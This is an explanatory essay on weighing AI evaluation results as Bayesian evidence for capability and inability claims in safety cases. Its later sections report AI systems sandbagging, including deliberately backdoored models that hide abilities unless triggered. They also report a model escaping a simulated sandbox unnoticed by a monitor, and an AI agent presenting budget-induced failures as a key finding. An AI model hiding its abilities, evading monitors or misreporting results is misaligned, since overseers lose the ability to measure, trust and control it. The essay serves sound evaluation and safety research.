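# Weighing AI Evaluation Results as Evidence for Capability Claims

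## The question the method asks and the ideas it uses

AI developers and outside testers find out what a model can do mainly through behavioural evaluations, in which they judge it by what it does on set tasks, without looking inside it. People use the results to support claims about the model. A capability claim is a statement that a model can do a certain kind of thing under stated conditions, and an inability claim is a statement that it cannot. For example, a developer makes a capability claim after its model passes a set of programming problems, or someone makes an inability claim after a model fails a set of hacking exercises.

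Inability claims are important in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written them in this structured form since the 1990s, and AI developers have recently adopted them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main forms the argument can take for an AI system. A developer can argue that the system lacks the ability to cause a given harm, that it has the ability but controls prevent the harm, or that it has the ability but can be trusted not to use it. The inability argument is the simplest, and it relies heavily on tests that the model failed.

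A model can fail a test and still have the ability, perhaps because the time limit was too short or a tool broke halfway through. Even a good programmer sometimes fails to finish a project. Before concluding from a failure that a model can't do something, evaluators should therefore ask whether the result would be more expected if that claim were true than if it were false. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked this about the tests behind a published safety case for one of Google DeepMind's models. If a test is so hard that every existing model fails it, a failure is just as expected from a capable model as from an incapable one, so it is no evidence of inability, even if testers repeat the test many times.

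### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory gives the question an exact form. Suppose the inability claim C is that a model cannot complete multi-day software projects, and the evidence E is that it failed one test project. The counterclaim, not-C, is that the model can complete such projects. A reviewer judges that a model without the ability would fail this test with probability 0.95, and that a model with the ability would still fail it with probability 0.30. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

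Each of these two numbers is a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed result if a particular claim is true. With E for the result and C for the claim, they are written P(E | C) = 0.95 and P(E | not-C) = 0.30, where the upright bar means "given". They don't have to add up to 1, because the first applies if C is true and the second if C is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the result has no bearing on the claim.

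How probable the claim is after the test also depends on how probable it was before. The prior is the probability that the reviewer gives to C before taking the evidence into account, P(C), and the posterior is the probability afterwards, P(C | E). Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

The awkward term is P(E), the probability of a failure whether or not the model has the ability. It drops out if one writes the same equation for not-C and divides the first equation by the second. What remains is a relation between odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

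P(C | E) / P(not-C | E) = (P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)) × (P(C) / P(not-C))

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is about 3.2 for the failed project. A reviewer who starts at a probability of 0.5 has prior odds of 1, which rise to about 3.2, a probability of 0.76. A reviewer who starts at 0.2 has prior odds of 0.25, which rise to 0.79, a probability of 0.44.

Counting models gives the same answer without algebra. If the prior probability that a model lacks the ability is 0.2, then 200 out of 1,000 models would lack it. Of those 200, 190 would fail the test, as would 240 of the 800 that have the ability. That makes 430 failures, 190 of them by models that lack the ability, so a model that fails has a probability of 190/430, or about 0.44, of lacking it.

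Alan Turing explained the rule this way in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (typeset edition 2015), a codebreaking paper he wrote during the Second World War. He supposed that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two in three of these die in their beds, and that only one in four of the others do. He called these figures "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". If a man died in his bed, the likelihood ratio in favour of heart failure is 8/3, or about 2.7. But heart failure was the less common cause to begin with, so the odds that he died of it are still only 2 to 3, and he probably died of something else.

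Eliminating P(E) moves much of the difficulty into P(E | not-C), because not-C covers every way the claim could be false. In the software example, it includes a model that completes nearly all such projects but did unusually badly on this evaluation, a model that completes about half of them, and a model that concealed its ability on purpose. The figure of 0.30 has to be an average over all these possibilities, weighted by how plausible each one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) makes the related point that likelihoods are generally less objective on what it calls the catch-all hypothesis, the bare statement that none of the listed explanations is right, than on a definite hypothesis.

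The reliability of a likelihood ratio depends on which alternatives its denominator includes, as Turing found in his own work. He considered three messages that each had V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th, and calculated odds of about 60 to 1 that this was a rule of the cipher rather than chance. He then called the argument "to some extent fallacious" because he had compared the rule with only one alternative, wholly random letters. VG might have been the cipher's substitute for a common pair such as TH.

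### Confirmation and the posterior

In the software example, the failed project multiplied by 3.2 both reviewers' odds that the model lacks the ability. One reviewer now puts that probability at 0.76, while the other puts it at 0.44 and so thinks the model probably has the ability. Neither has misread the test. They agree on the confirmation, which is the support that the evidence adds to the claim, but disagree on the posterior, which is how probable the claim now is overall.

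It is easy to confuse confidence in a claim with the strength of the evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, warn that a high posterior may come almost entirely from a high prior. Someone who was already 95% sure that a model can't run a software project will still be 95% sure after a worthless test, and may well cite the test as the reason.

The gap is clearest if we also consider the case in which the model had completed the project. On the same invented numbers, a model without the ability would complete it with probability 0.05 (by luck, say), and a model with the ability would do so with probability 0.70. The likelihood ratio for a completed project is then 0.05 / 0.70, or about 0.07, which counts heavily against C.

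| Prior probability of C | Posterior after a failed project | Posterior after a completed project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.88 |

In the bottom row, a reviewer who starts at 0.99 ends up thinking that the model probably lacks the ability whether it passes or fails the test. If "the evidence confirms the claim" just means that the claim is probable given the evidence, then both a failure and a success confirm the inability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's treatment of confirmation calls this sense of the word "firmness", a term from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and contrasts it with "relevance", in which evidence confirms a claim only by raising its probability. Weighing test results requires the relevance sense, because under it a result and its opposite can never both confirm the same claim. The encyclopedia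 gives the example of a forensic psychiatrist who takes a child's report of abuse as evidence of a father's guilt, and would have taken the child's denial as evidence of guilt too. An evaluator who reads every failure as inability and every success as a fluke is reasoning in the same way.

*Inductive Logic* gives a medical example in which the likelihoods are based on known error rates. An HIV test is positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 20. If 10% of the patient's group has the virus, a positive result raises the patient's probability of infection to 0.69. If only one in a thousand has it, the same result raises the probability to just 0.02. That is still about a twentyfold increase and a good reason to do a second, more accurate test, but the patient is very probably uninfected.

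People are bad at distinguishing how strongly evidence supports a claim from how probable the claim is. Bloomfield and Rushby give the standard example of a disease that affects 1% of a population and a test that catches every case but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. When asked how probable the disease is after a positive test, people give answers that average about 85%, but the correct figure is a little over 9%. Psychologists usually attribute this error to neglect of the prior. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a kinder explanation, that people are reporting how strongly the test supports the diagnosis, and that support is indeed strong. They may be right, but an official who treats the 85% as the probability that a patient is ill will still be wrong, as will one who makes the same mistake about whether a model is harmless.

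Someone deciding on a deployment needs the posterior probability that the model lacks the dangerous ability, while someone assessing the test needs to know how much the test contributed. Bloomfield and Rushby first use a measure of confirmation to judge whether the evidence is weighty enough to support its step in the argument, and only then use the posterior as the degree of confidence to carry into the rest of the case. The likelihood ratio also helps when people disagree. *Inductive Logic* observes that "the likelihood ratios carry the full import of the evidence", so two reviewers with very different priors can still argue productively about how strong the evidence from a particular test is. They do have to agree roughly on the likelihoods, which is easier with a blood test than with an AI evaluation.

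### Where the ideas came from

The components are about a century old. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability*, which treated probability as a logical relation between premises and a conclusion they support but do not prove. Bloomfield and Rushby credit him with one of the first measures of confirmation, which compares the posterior with the prior, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists him among those who understood confirmation as firmness. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published the odds form of the rule, also in 1921, according to the statistician I. J. Good's survey *Weight of Evidence*.

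Turing arrived at the rule by himself. Good, who was his main statistical assistant in 1941, describes the work in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979). When Good remarked to him that the idea was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, Turing answered "I suppose so". Turing called the likelihood ratio the "factor in favour of a hypothesis", and his team took logarithms of the factors so that they could add up scores from many small clues instead of multiplying. They named their unit the ban, after Banbury, where a printer produced their score sheets. Good thought a tenth of a ban, or deciban, was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that a person can feel. The failed software project would be worth five decibans.

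Secrecy kept this work from philosophers, who reached the same ideas more slowly. Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* appeared in 1950, and over the following decades confirmation theory grew into a field with many rival formulas for the strength of evidence. Philosophers in the field also long confused firmness with relevance. In the 1950s, Karl Popper presented as an important discovery his claim that the degree to which evidence corroborates a theory cannot be a probability. Good noted in *Weight of Evidence* that a dozen British codebreakers had taken this for granted eighteen years earlier.

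*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) brought the ideas into safety engineering in their present form, as part of a stricter method for building and judging safety cases. The method requires, among other things, that evidence discriminate between a claim and its counterclaim, since weak evidence could support either. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether a program's output on a test is correct. Engineers claim that the oracle is sound because they validated it thoroughly against the previous version of the system. Without further information, Bloomfield and Rushby score this evidence at zero, even though it looks fairly strong. If the requirements have changed since that version, an oracle that misjudges the new requirements would have done just as well on the old version. They add that in most cases they would not put numbers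 on such judgements, and that an informal assessment with grades like low, medium and high can still bring significant benefits.

Five years later, Barrett, Fox and colleagues brought the method to AI by applying Assurance 2.0 to part of an inability argument about cyberattacks. They found it hard to justify numbers for their confidence, but trying to do so exposed weak points in the argument. The 2026 review of Google DeepMind's safety case then applied the method to another developer's published test results. Its reviewers asked the question about each claim separately and answered in words rather than numbers.

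## Stating the claim that the result is meant to support

A test result has a likelihood ratio only in relation to a particular claim, so the same result can support a narrow claim well but barely support a broad one. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, for example, the reviewers judged that one set of tests moderately supported a claim about the test tasks but only weakly supported a claim about the model in deployment.

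In the software example, a model failed one multi-day project. Someone could take that failure as evidence that the model cannot complete such projects in this test set-up (the set-up claim), that the model cannot complete them at all (the model claim), or that no deployed system built on the model can complete them (the deployment claim). Using figures that are also invented, a failure has a probability of 0.95 if any one of these claims is true. The probability of a failure if the claim is false differs among the three claims.

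| Inability claim | Probability of failure if the claim is true | Probability of failure if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up claim | 0.95 | 0.125 | 7.6 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Model claim | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Deployment claim | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The set-up claim is false only if the model can complete such projects with exactly the tools, instructions and time limit that the testers gave it. Such a model would fail this test 12.5% of the time. The model claim is also false if the model can do the work but needs a better prompt or another day. A model like that would fail this test 95% of the time, as often as a model with no ability. The deployment claim is false in still more cases, because a company could give the model a long-term memory, a second model to check its work, or an engineer to answer its questions.

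Broadening an inability claim therefore adds to not-C models that were going to fail this test anyway. The figures of 0.30 and 0.60 are weighted averages of the two failure rates:

0.30 ≈ 0.79 × 0.125 + 0.21 × 0.95

0.60 ≈ 0.42 × 0.125 + 0.58 × 0.95

So 0.60 is the right figure if 58% of the models that could do the work in some deployed system could not do it in the test set-up. More tests of the same kind won't help much, because a set-up that blocks the ability will block it every time. If the model failed ten such projects instead of one, the ratio for the deployment claim would rise from 1.6 to 1.7, and further failures would not raise it further.

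The broad claim also has a lower prior, because it can be false in more ways. A reviewer who gives the model claim a prior of 0.50 and accepts the percentages above has to give the set-up claim 0.61 and the deployment claim 0.07. After the failed project, this reviewer is 92% sure that the model can't do the work in the test set-up, but still thinks that some deployed system very likely could.

### From what was measured to what is useful

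Bloomfield and Rushby split the use of evidence into two steps. The lower step goes from the evidence to a claim about "something measured", which stays close to what the testers observed. The upper step goes from that claim to one about "something useful", the kind needed for the safety case. For example, engineers may observe no failures in a certain number of tests (measured) and conclude that the system is 99% reliable (useful). For an AI model, the upper step might go from "it completed none of the 20 projects" to "it cannot complete such projects".

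To support the measured claim, testers have to show that they tested the real system, used trustworthy equipment and scoring, and ran the tests correctly. For the useful claim, they need a theory that explains why the measurement bears on the property they care about. Bloomfield and Rushby apply confirmation measures to the useful claim.

They illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked its Statistical Research Group in New York where to add armour to its planes. The planes that had come back damaged had 1.11 bullet holes per square foot in the engine, 1.55 in the fuel system, 1.73 in the fuselage and 1.8 in the rest of the plane. The fuselage had the most holes per square foot of the three named parts, so it looked like the best place for armour.

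The planes in the sample had the heaviest damage on the fuselage. Deciding where to put armour requires a claim about survival, but every plane in the sample had survived. The counts therefore support the claim that a plane can take heavier damage to its fuselage than to any other part and still get home. Planes with badly damaged engines had not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting the armour where the returning planes had no bullet holes.

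AI evaluators and AI models can both make a similar mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI has been giving models samples of its staff's work. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on some other models, it set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could produce) so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was accurate, but the failures were a result of the token budget and did not show what the models could do.

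It is also unsafe to assume that evidence for one claim supports everything that follows from it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a card that turns out to be an ace. Learning this raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, a likelihood ratio of 17. The ace of hearts is red, but half of all aces are red, as are half of all cards, so the ratio for "the card is red" is 1. Reviewers therefore have to work out the ratio for the claim they will actually use.

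### Three questions to ask of an evaluation suite

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case asked three questions about each suite of tests: how well the tasks represent the ability named in the claim (proxy validity), whether the results reliably show that the model did badly or well on those tasks (performance), and how far a result on the test supports a claim about real use (transfer). Performance concerns whether the measured claim is right, while proxy validity and transfer concern the step from that claim to the useful claim.

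A suite can provide good evidence on one question and poor evidence on another. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined three benchmarks of paid work, including the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for real clients. The projects are realistic, but the designers chose only ones whose results people can judge by looking or listening. The index is therefore mostly multimedia work and is a better proxy for video editing than for remote labour in general.

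Brand and Burnham suspected that the low scores in the original evaluations understated what the models could do. The models had one hour in total for projects that had taken freelancers an average of 29 hours, and much of the relevant software was missing. Models work faster than people, so the time limit was less unreasonable than it sounds. The testers later extended it and installed more software.

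As for transfer, each project comes with a complete brief and all the necessary files, and the model submits its work without discussing it with the client. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores on the three benchmarks would not imply that AI can take over whole jobs. This setup limits what a success shows more than what a failure shows. A model that fails when given everything it needs is unlikely to do better when it has to find the files and work out what the client wants, unless the real job also comes with better tools.

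### The theory of capability behind a score

An evaluator can't establish proxy validity without knowing what the capability is. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators usually don't state what it is. A score is evidence of a capability only given a theory of what the capability is and how it produces right and wrong answers, even though the score looks like a direct measurement.

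Most benchmarks report the share of questions that a model got right. That amounts to classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error and every question is equally informative. Item response theory, which many standardised tests for people use, allows for differences between questions. In its simplest form,

P(correct answer) = σ(aθ − b)

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two models with the same accuracy can have different abilities under this theory, if one of them got harder questions right.

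A cognitive diagnostic model replaces the single ability with a list of skills and a map of which questions need which skills. Each question has two error rates: a slip probability s, that someone with the necessary skills answers wrongly, and a guess probability g, that someone without them answers correctly. A wrong answer therefore has probability 1 − g if the test-taker lacks the necessary skills and s if they have them, which gives a likelihood ratio of (1 − g)/s in favour of the claim that they lack them. With g = 0.05 and s = 0.30, the ratio is 3.2, as in the software example. A Bayesian network skill model lets some skills depend on others.

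Jo and Wilson applied these four theories to the same results, from seven open models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models did eight tasks, such as saying which of two words has more letters, recognising sarcasm and recommending films, with each question phrased in several ways. The models ranked in mostly the same order under classical test theory and item response theory. However, one Qwen model was equally accurate on the sarcasm task and a task about categories of words. Its estimated ability under item response theory was lower on sarcasm because the category questions were harder.

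The two skill-based theories gave different estimates of social reasoning. Many models did badly at recommending films, and the cognitive diagnostic model could account for this only by lowering their scores for social reasoning. The Bayesian network included an extra skill, world knowledge, which the film questions also needed. It attributed much of the failure to world knowledge, so its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

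Jo and Wilson chose the skills and the map themselves and had no independent measure of whether the models lacked social reasoning, so the experiment can't settle which estimate is better. It does show that the same wrong answers can be strong or weak evidence of a particular inability, depending on which other explanations the evaluator has allowed for. The agreement between the two simpler theories suggests that the choice of theory matters less for a rough ranking of models than for a claim about a specific skill.

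They also warn against treating an AI model's mistakes as random noise, which is how theories made for people tend to treat human mistakes. A model's answers can shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings or the earlier conversation. Averaging over a thousand questions won't remove such a shift if the same team wrote them all in the same style.

One objection is that benchmarks are engineering tools, which only need to be simple and track progress roughly. Jo and Wilson accept this use but point out that people often reuse the scores as evidence about what a model can do. They recommend repeating the analysis under another plausible theory and reporting any conclusions that change.

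### Why inferences from benchmarks don't chain together

Evaluators seldom go from a score to a decision in one step. They may reason that a model has a high score, so it is good at reasoning, so a product built on it will do legal research well, so lawyers who check its output will produce sound work. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that such a chain can fail even if there is good evidence for every link. Where Warr(C₁) means that there is enough evidence for an inference C₁, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making inference C₁ and then C₂, the principle is

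Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

The usual reason is that one study's conclusion isn't the next study's starting point. For example, one study might test a base model on legal questions with the relevant text supplied, while the next tests how well lawyers correct memos from a product that searches for its own sources, though both are about "legal tasks". Reynolds proposes comparing five things between each study and the next: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. If any of them differs, someone has to supply evidence that the difference doesn't matter. Even when all five match, it may not be valid to combine the results, for instance because the two studies share data and so their errors are related.

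Reynolds uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "projectible" for an inference from observed to unobserved cases that there is good reason to make. Goodman's puzzle was that any set of observations fits many incompatible generalisations. A model that does well on a legal benchmark may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering questions about a supplied text, or only at recognising familiar kinds of question. All three descriptions predict the same score, so the likelihood ratio between any two is 1, and more questions of the same kind won't change it. A task that requires finding current case law could distinguish between them.

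Reynolds cites a real case in which companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations on the basis of how they were built, and a later study found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Reynolds concedes that the theory of educational testing already has room for the principle, so the new contribution is mainly the procedure for checking joins. The principle still allows chains, since a study of the right comparison can supply a missing link, but it is often simpler to test the deployed system directly and leave the benchmark out of the argument.

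Epoch AI evaluates models with both a benchmark index and direct tests of real work, so the two can be compared. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In the direct tests, Epoch's staff grade a model's work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's, and a score of 100% means they could safely hand over the task. Hong and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on these tests in October 2026. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the models were also close on the index, with 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra.

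Newer versions also fell short of the full standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others and found that none of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A leading score on the index therefore did not mean that a model could take over this work. A single index can also hide differences between subjects. Among the October models, Lee found that Astra was ahead on the overall index but behind on software engineering, by 164 to 167.

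The October round used only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so its averages may depend partly on which tasks Epoch chose. Results from the tests of real work may also not transfer to other settings, since the tests cover the work of one research organisation.

### What a well-stated claim specifies

To avoid these problems, a claim has to specify the system tested, its tools, the effort allowed, the conditions, the threshold for success and the period for which the claim holds.

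The system is a particular version of a model together with whatever surrounds it. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. Such details can change a result substantially. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the organisation that runs the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 recorded 62.7% for Astra with its standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a different adapter. The lower score came at the maximum setting for reasoning effort, so a low effort setting doesn't explain it. Whether Astra can solve nearly all of these puzzles therefore depends on the set-up.

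Conditions include who will use the system and for what. Google DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Android and Gmail. The threshold matters because, as Epoch found, a model can meet two-thirds of the requirements for a piece of work and still produce something every employer would send back. Google DeepMind's case also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident.

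A claim needs to cover a stated period because developers keep improving their models and the tools around them. The reviewers noted that developers work to increase some of the abilities that an inability case is meant to show are missing. They asked for an explanation of what observed behaviour would make the case invalid.

The decision that a claim is meant to inform should determine how broad the claim is, even if narrowing it would make the evidence look stronger. In the software example, the set-up claim has the best ratio of the three, but it is little use to someone deciding whether to release the model to companies that will build their own set-ups. If the evidence for a broader claim is too weak, the remedy is to test the model in more of those set-ups.

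A usable version of the software claim might be: "Working alone with a code editor, a terminal and web access, this version of the model cannot complete more than one in ten software projects that take a professional three to five days, even with five attempts of up to 48 hours each. A project is complete if an experienced reviewer would accept it without changes. This claim holds until the next scheduled tests in six months." If a company gives the model a long-term memory or an engineer to help it, the claim no longer applies, and someone has to run new tests.

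## How likely is a failed test if the model has the ability?

How strongly a failed test supports an inability claim depends mainly on P(E | not-C), the probability that a model with the ability would fail anyway. P(E | C), the probability that a model without the ability would fail, is usually close to 1, so reviewers have little reason to argue about it. In the software example, P(E | not-C) is 0.30 and P(E | C) is 0.95, so the failed project multiplies the odds of inability by about 3.2. If P(E | not-C) were 0.06, it would multiply them by about 16.

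A capable model might fail a test because the testers gave it a poor prompt or because it refused the task. Each of these is a rival explanation, a way the same result could occur even if the claim that the model lacks the ability is false. To estimate P(E | not-C), a reviewer adds up the probabilities of the rival explanations.

### Adding up the rival explanations

The reviewer lists the ways in which a capable model could have failed and gives each one a weight, which is its probability given not-C. The reviewer then multiplies each weight by the chance of failure under that explanation and adds the results. With R₁, R₂ and so on for the explanations,

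P(E | not-C) = P(R₁ | not-C) × P(E | R₁, not-C) + P(R₂ | not-C) × P(E | R₂, not-C) + …

The weights have to add up to 1, so the list needs an entry for capable models that get a good test, since some of those fail too. It also has to count a model with two problems only once.

The shortest list has two entries. Suppose that 80% of capable models get a good test and fail it 12.5% of the time, while the other 20% get a bad test and always fail it:

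0.80 × 0.125 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30

This is the 0.30 from the software example. The earlier breakdown of this figure included a 5% chance that a badly tested model would pass, which is rounded down to zero here. The 12.5% is also an average. It is correct if, for instance, five in six of the well-tested models fail 5% of such projects and one in six fails half of them.

Another reviewer might think that half of capable models would get a bad test. The probability that a capable model fails is then 0.50 × 0.125 + 0.50 × 1, or about 0.56, and the likelihood ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.7. Starting from a prior of 0.5, this reviewer ends up 63% sure that the model lacks the ability, rather than 76%. The two reviewers saw the same failure and disagree only about the quality of the test. To get a ratio of at least 5 from this one project, a reviewer must believe that no more than about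 7% of capable models would get a bad test.

A fuller list divides the bad tests by cause. The weights here are invented, like the rest of the example.

| What happens to a capable model | Weight | Chance of failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gets a good test | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| The prompt or tools are too weak | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| It gets too little computing effort | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
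| It has no memory between sessions | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| It lacks a different skill that the task needs | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| It refuses | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| It sandbags | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.30 |

Out of 1,000 capable models, 300 would fail, 200 of them because of the bad tests. Separating the causes of failure helps because testers can check and fix each one. If they improved the prompt and tools enough to remove the prompt-and-tools row, its 6% would move to the top row, the total would fall to about 0.25, and the ratio would rise to 3.8.

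The claim determines which rows belong in the table. If the claim is that the model can't complete such projects without long-term memory, the memory row doesn't belong.

### Prompting, tools and computing effort

Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompting, tools or training, to get a model to show its full ability. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that, on some tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. The paper also shows how modest losses can compound. If a set-up has nine weaknesses and each reduces performance by 5%, 63% of performance remains, and if each reduces it by 10%, only 39% remains.

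Gringras and Salahshoor then try this with published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix. In their illustration, a weaker scaffold (the software that organises the model's work) leaves 53% of performance, and weaker tools leave 69% of that. Other losses, such as those from less reasoning and a lower-tier model, reduce the total to about 12% of the original performance. They acknowledge that this figure is very rough. Several of the comparisons also involve a change of model, and a strong part of a set-up can make up for a weak one.

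The effect of a prompt can be hard to predict. In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and others, testers tried a range of system prompts, or standing instructions, on several models (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Some apparently irrelevant prompts raised the scores of models that were not deliberately underperforming, and different models responded to different prompts. So if a model fails under a single prompt, even a sensible-looking one, it remains quite plausible that the model has the ability and the prompt failed to elicit it.

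Computing effort includes the time, the number of attempts and the amount of text that a model may produce. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI, which had a very low token budget, is an extreme case of limited effort. A run that hits such a limit fails whether or not the model has the ability, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Testers can check for this by counting the runs that ended at the limit, and by raising the limit to see if scores go up. If scores are still going up at the highest limit tested, any claim that the model lacks the ability needs to include that limit.

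Readers of published studies often can't make these checks. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 academic evaluations of language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Among those covering reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. A reader who doesn't know the setting has no grounds for treating it as an unlikely cause of a failed test, even though it may have been the best one.

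Many of the studies also tested models that were well behind the best ones available. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap is uncertain because most studies didn't report their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. In the 746 studies that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

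Testing an old model is fine if the claim is about that model. However, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A small model tested without tools would probably fail to diagnose patients even if a better model could, so its failure is weak evidence that AI can't diagnose patients. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the tests on newer models, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change.

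### Memory, other skills and refusal

A project that takes several days may involve more text than a model can handle at once. A capable programmer who forgot each morning what they had done the day before would also struggle. If testers run the project as one session, or as several with no notes carried over, the model may fail because it lacks memory, even if it has the skill to do the work.

A task may also require a skill that the claim doesn't mention. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one test consisted of hacking exercises that a model had to solve by running commands through a tool. One model kept getting the tool calls wrong. It was sandbagging, but the testers couldn't be sure, because a small model known to be honest made some similar mistakes. Such a failure is weak evidence about a model's knowledge of computer security. The film questions in Jo and Wilson's experiment had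 the same problem, because they required world knowledge as well as social reasoning.

Whether a missing skill counts as a rival explanation depends on how people will use the model. If an attacker would need the model to run its own commands, a model that can't call tools can't carry out the attack. If the attacker could run the commands for it, the test has missed an ability that matters. Evaluators can address this by helping the model with the missing skill and seeing whether it still fails.

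Refusals are easier to spot, since the model usually says it won't do the task, but they can still have a large effect on a score. In tests for AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, without alerting a monitor. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. When it tried in the most weakly defended sandbox, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time. Counting refusals as failures would cut that to about 16%, if its refusal rate in that sandbox was also 64%.

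The lower figure might help someone who wants to know how the model behaves, but it is a misleading measure of what the model can do. A developer who relies on refusals to prevent harm is not arguing that the model is unable to cause it.

Removing refusals doesn't guarantee full effort. Taylor and colleagues trained models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but two sandbagging models did no better on the tests.

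### Sandbagging

A model sandbags when it hides its true ability by performing below it on a test. Sandbagging differs from the other rival explanations for a failed test because the model may also hide the signs that it is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues set two teams of three or four people against each other to find out how well people can detect it.

The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning that they performed below their ability, unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The red team could use the trigger to check that the ability was there. Cedar sandbagged on many kinds of task and Oak only on the hacking exercises. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching between languages, to attract suspicion. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which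 tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were right to suspect Oak, but they also suspected all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. Cedar's internal activity did show signs of deception, but the blue team didn't trust those signs enough to act on them.

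Honest mistakes often looked deliberate. The honest model Yew was a padded copy of a small model that the blue team was already using as a trusted reference. The padding made Yew look bigger, so the team expected it to do better and found its errors suspicious. An AI agent that helped read the transcripts flagged another honest model's score of 49.9% as a possible calculated attempt to look average.

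The second phase gave the blue team another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. The team fine-tuned a model on a single correct demonstration of a task, then tested it again. Cedar's scores rose sharply, so the team identified it as a sandbagger. The team also became less suspicious of one of the honest models. But they had no time to train Oak on a hacking exercise and stopped suspecting it, so they finished with two of the five models classified correctly, still worse than chance.

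Taylor and colleagues later found that training Oak on one demonstration would have raised its score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points. Such training restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

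Some of the improvement was probably new learning. Oak's hidden trigger raised its score by only 13 points, far less than the training did. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one game, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

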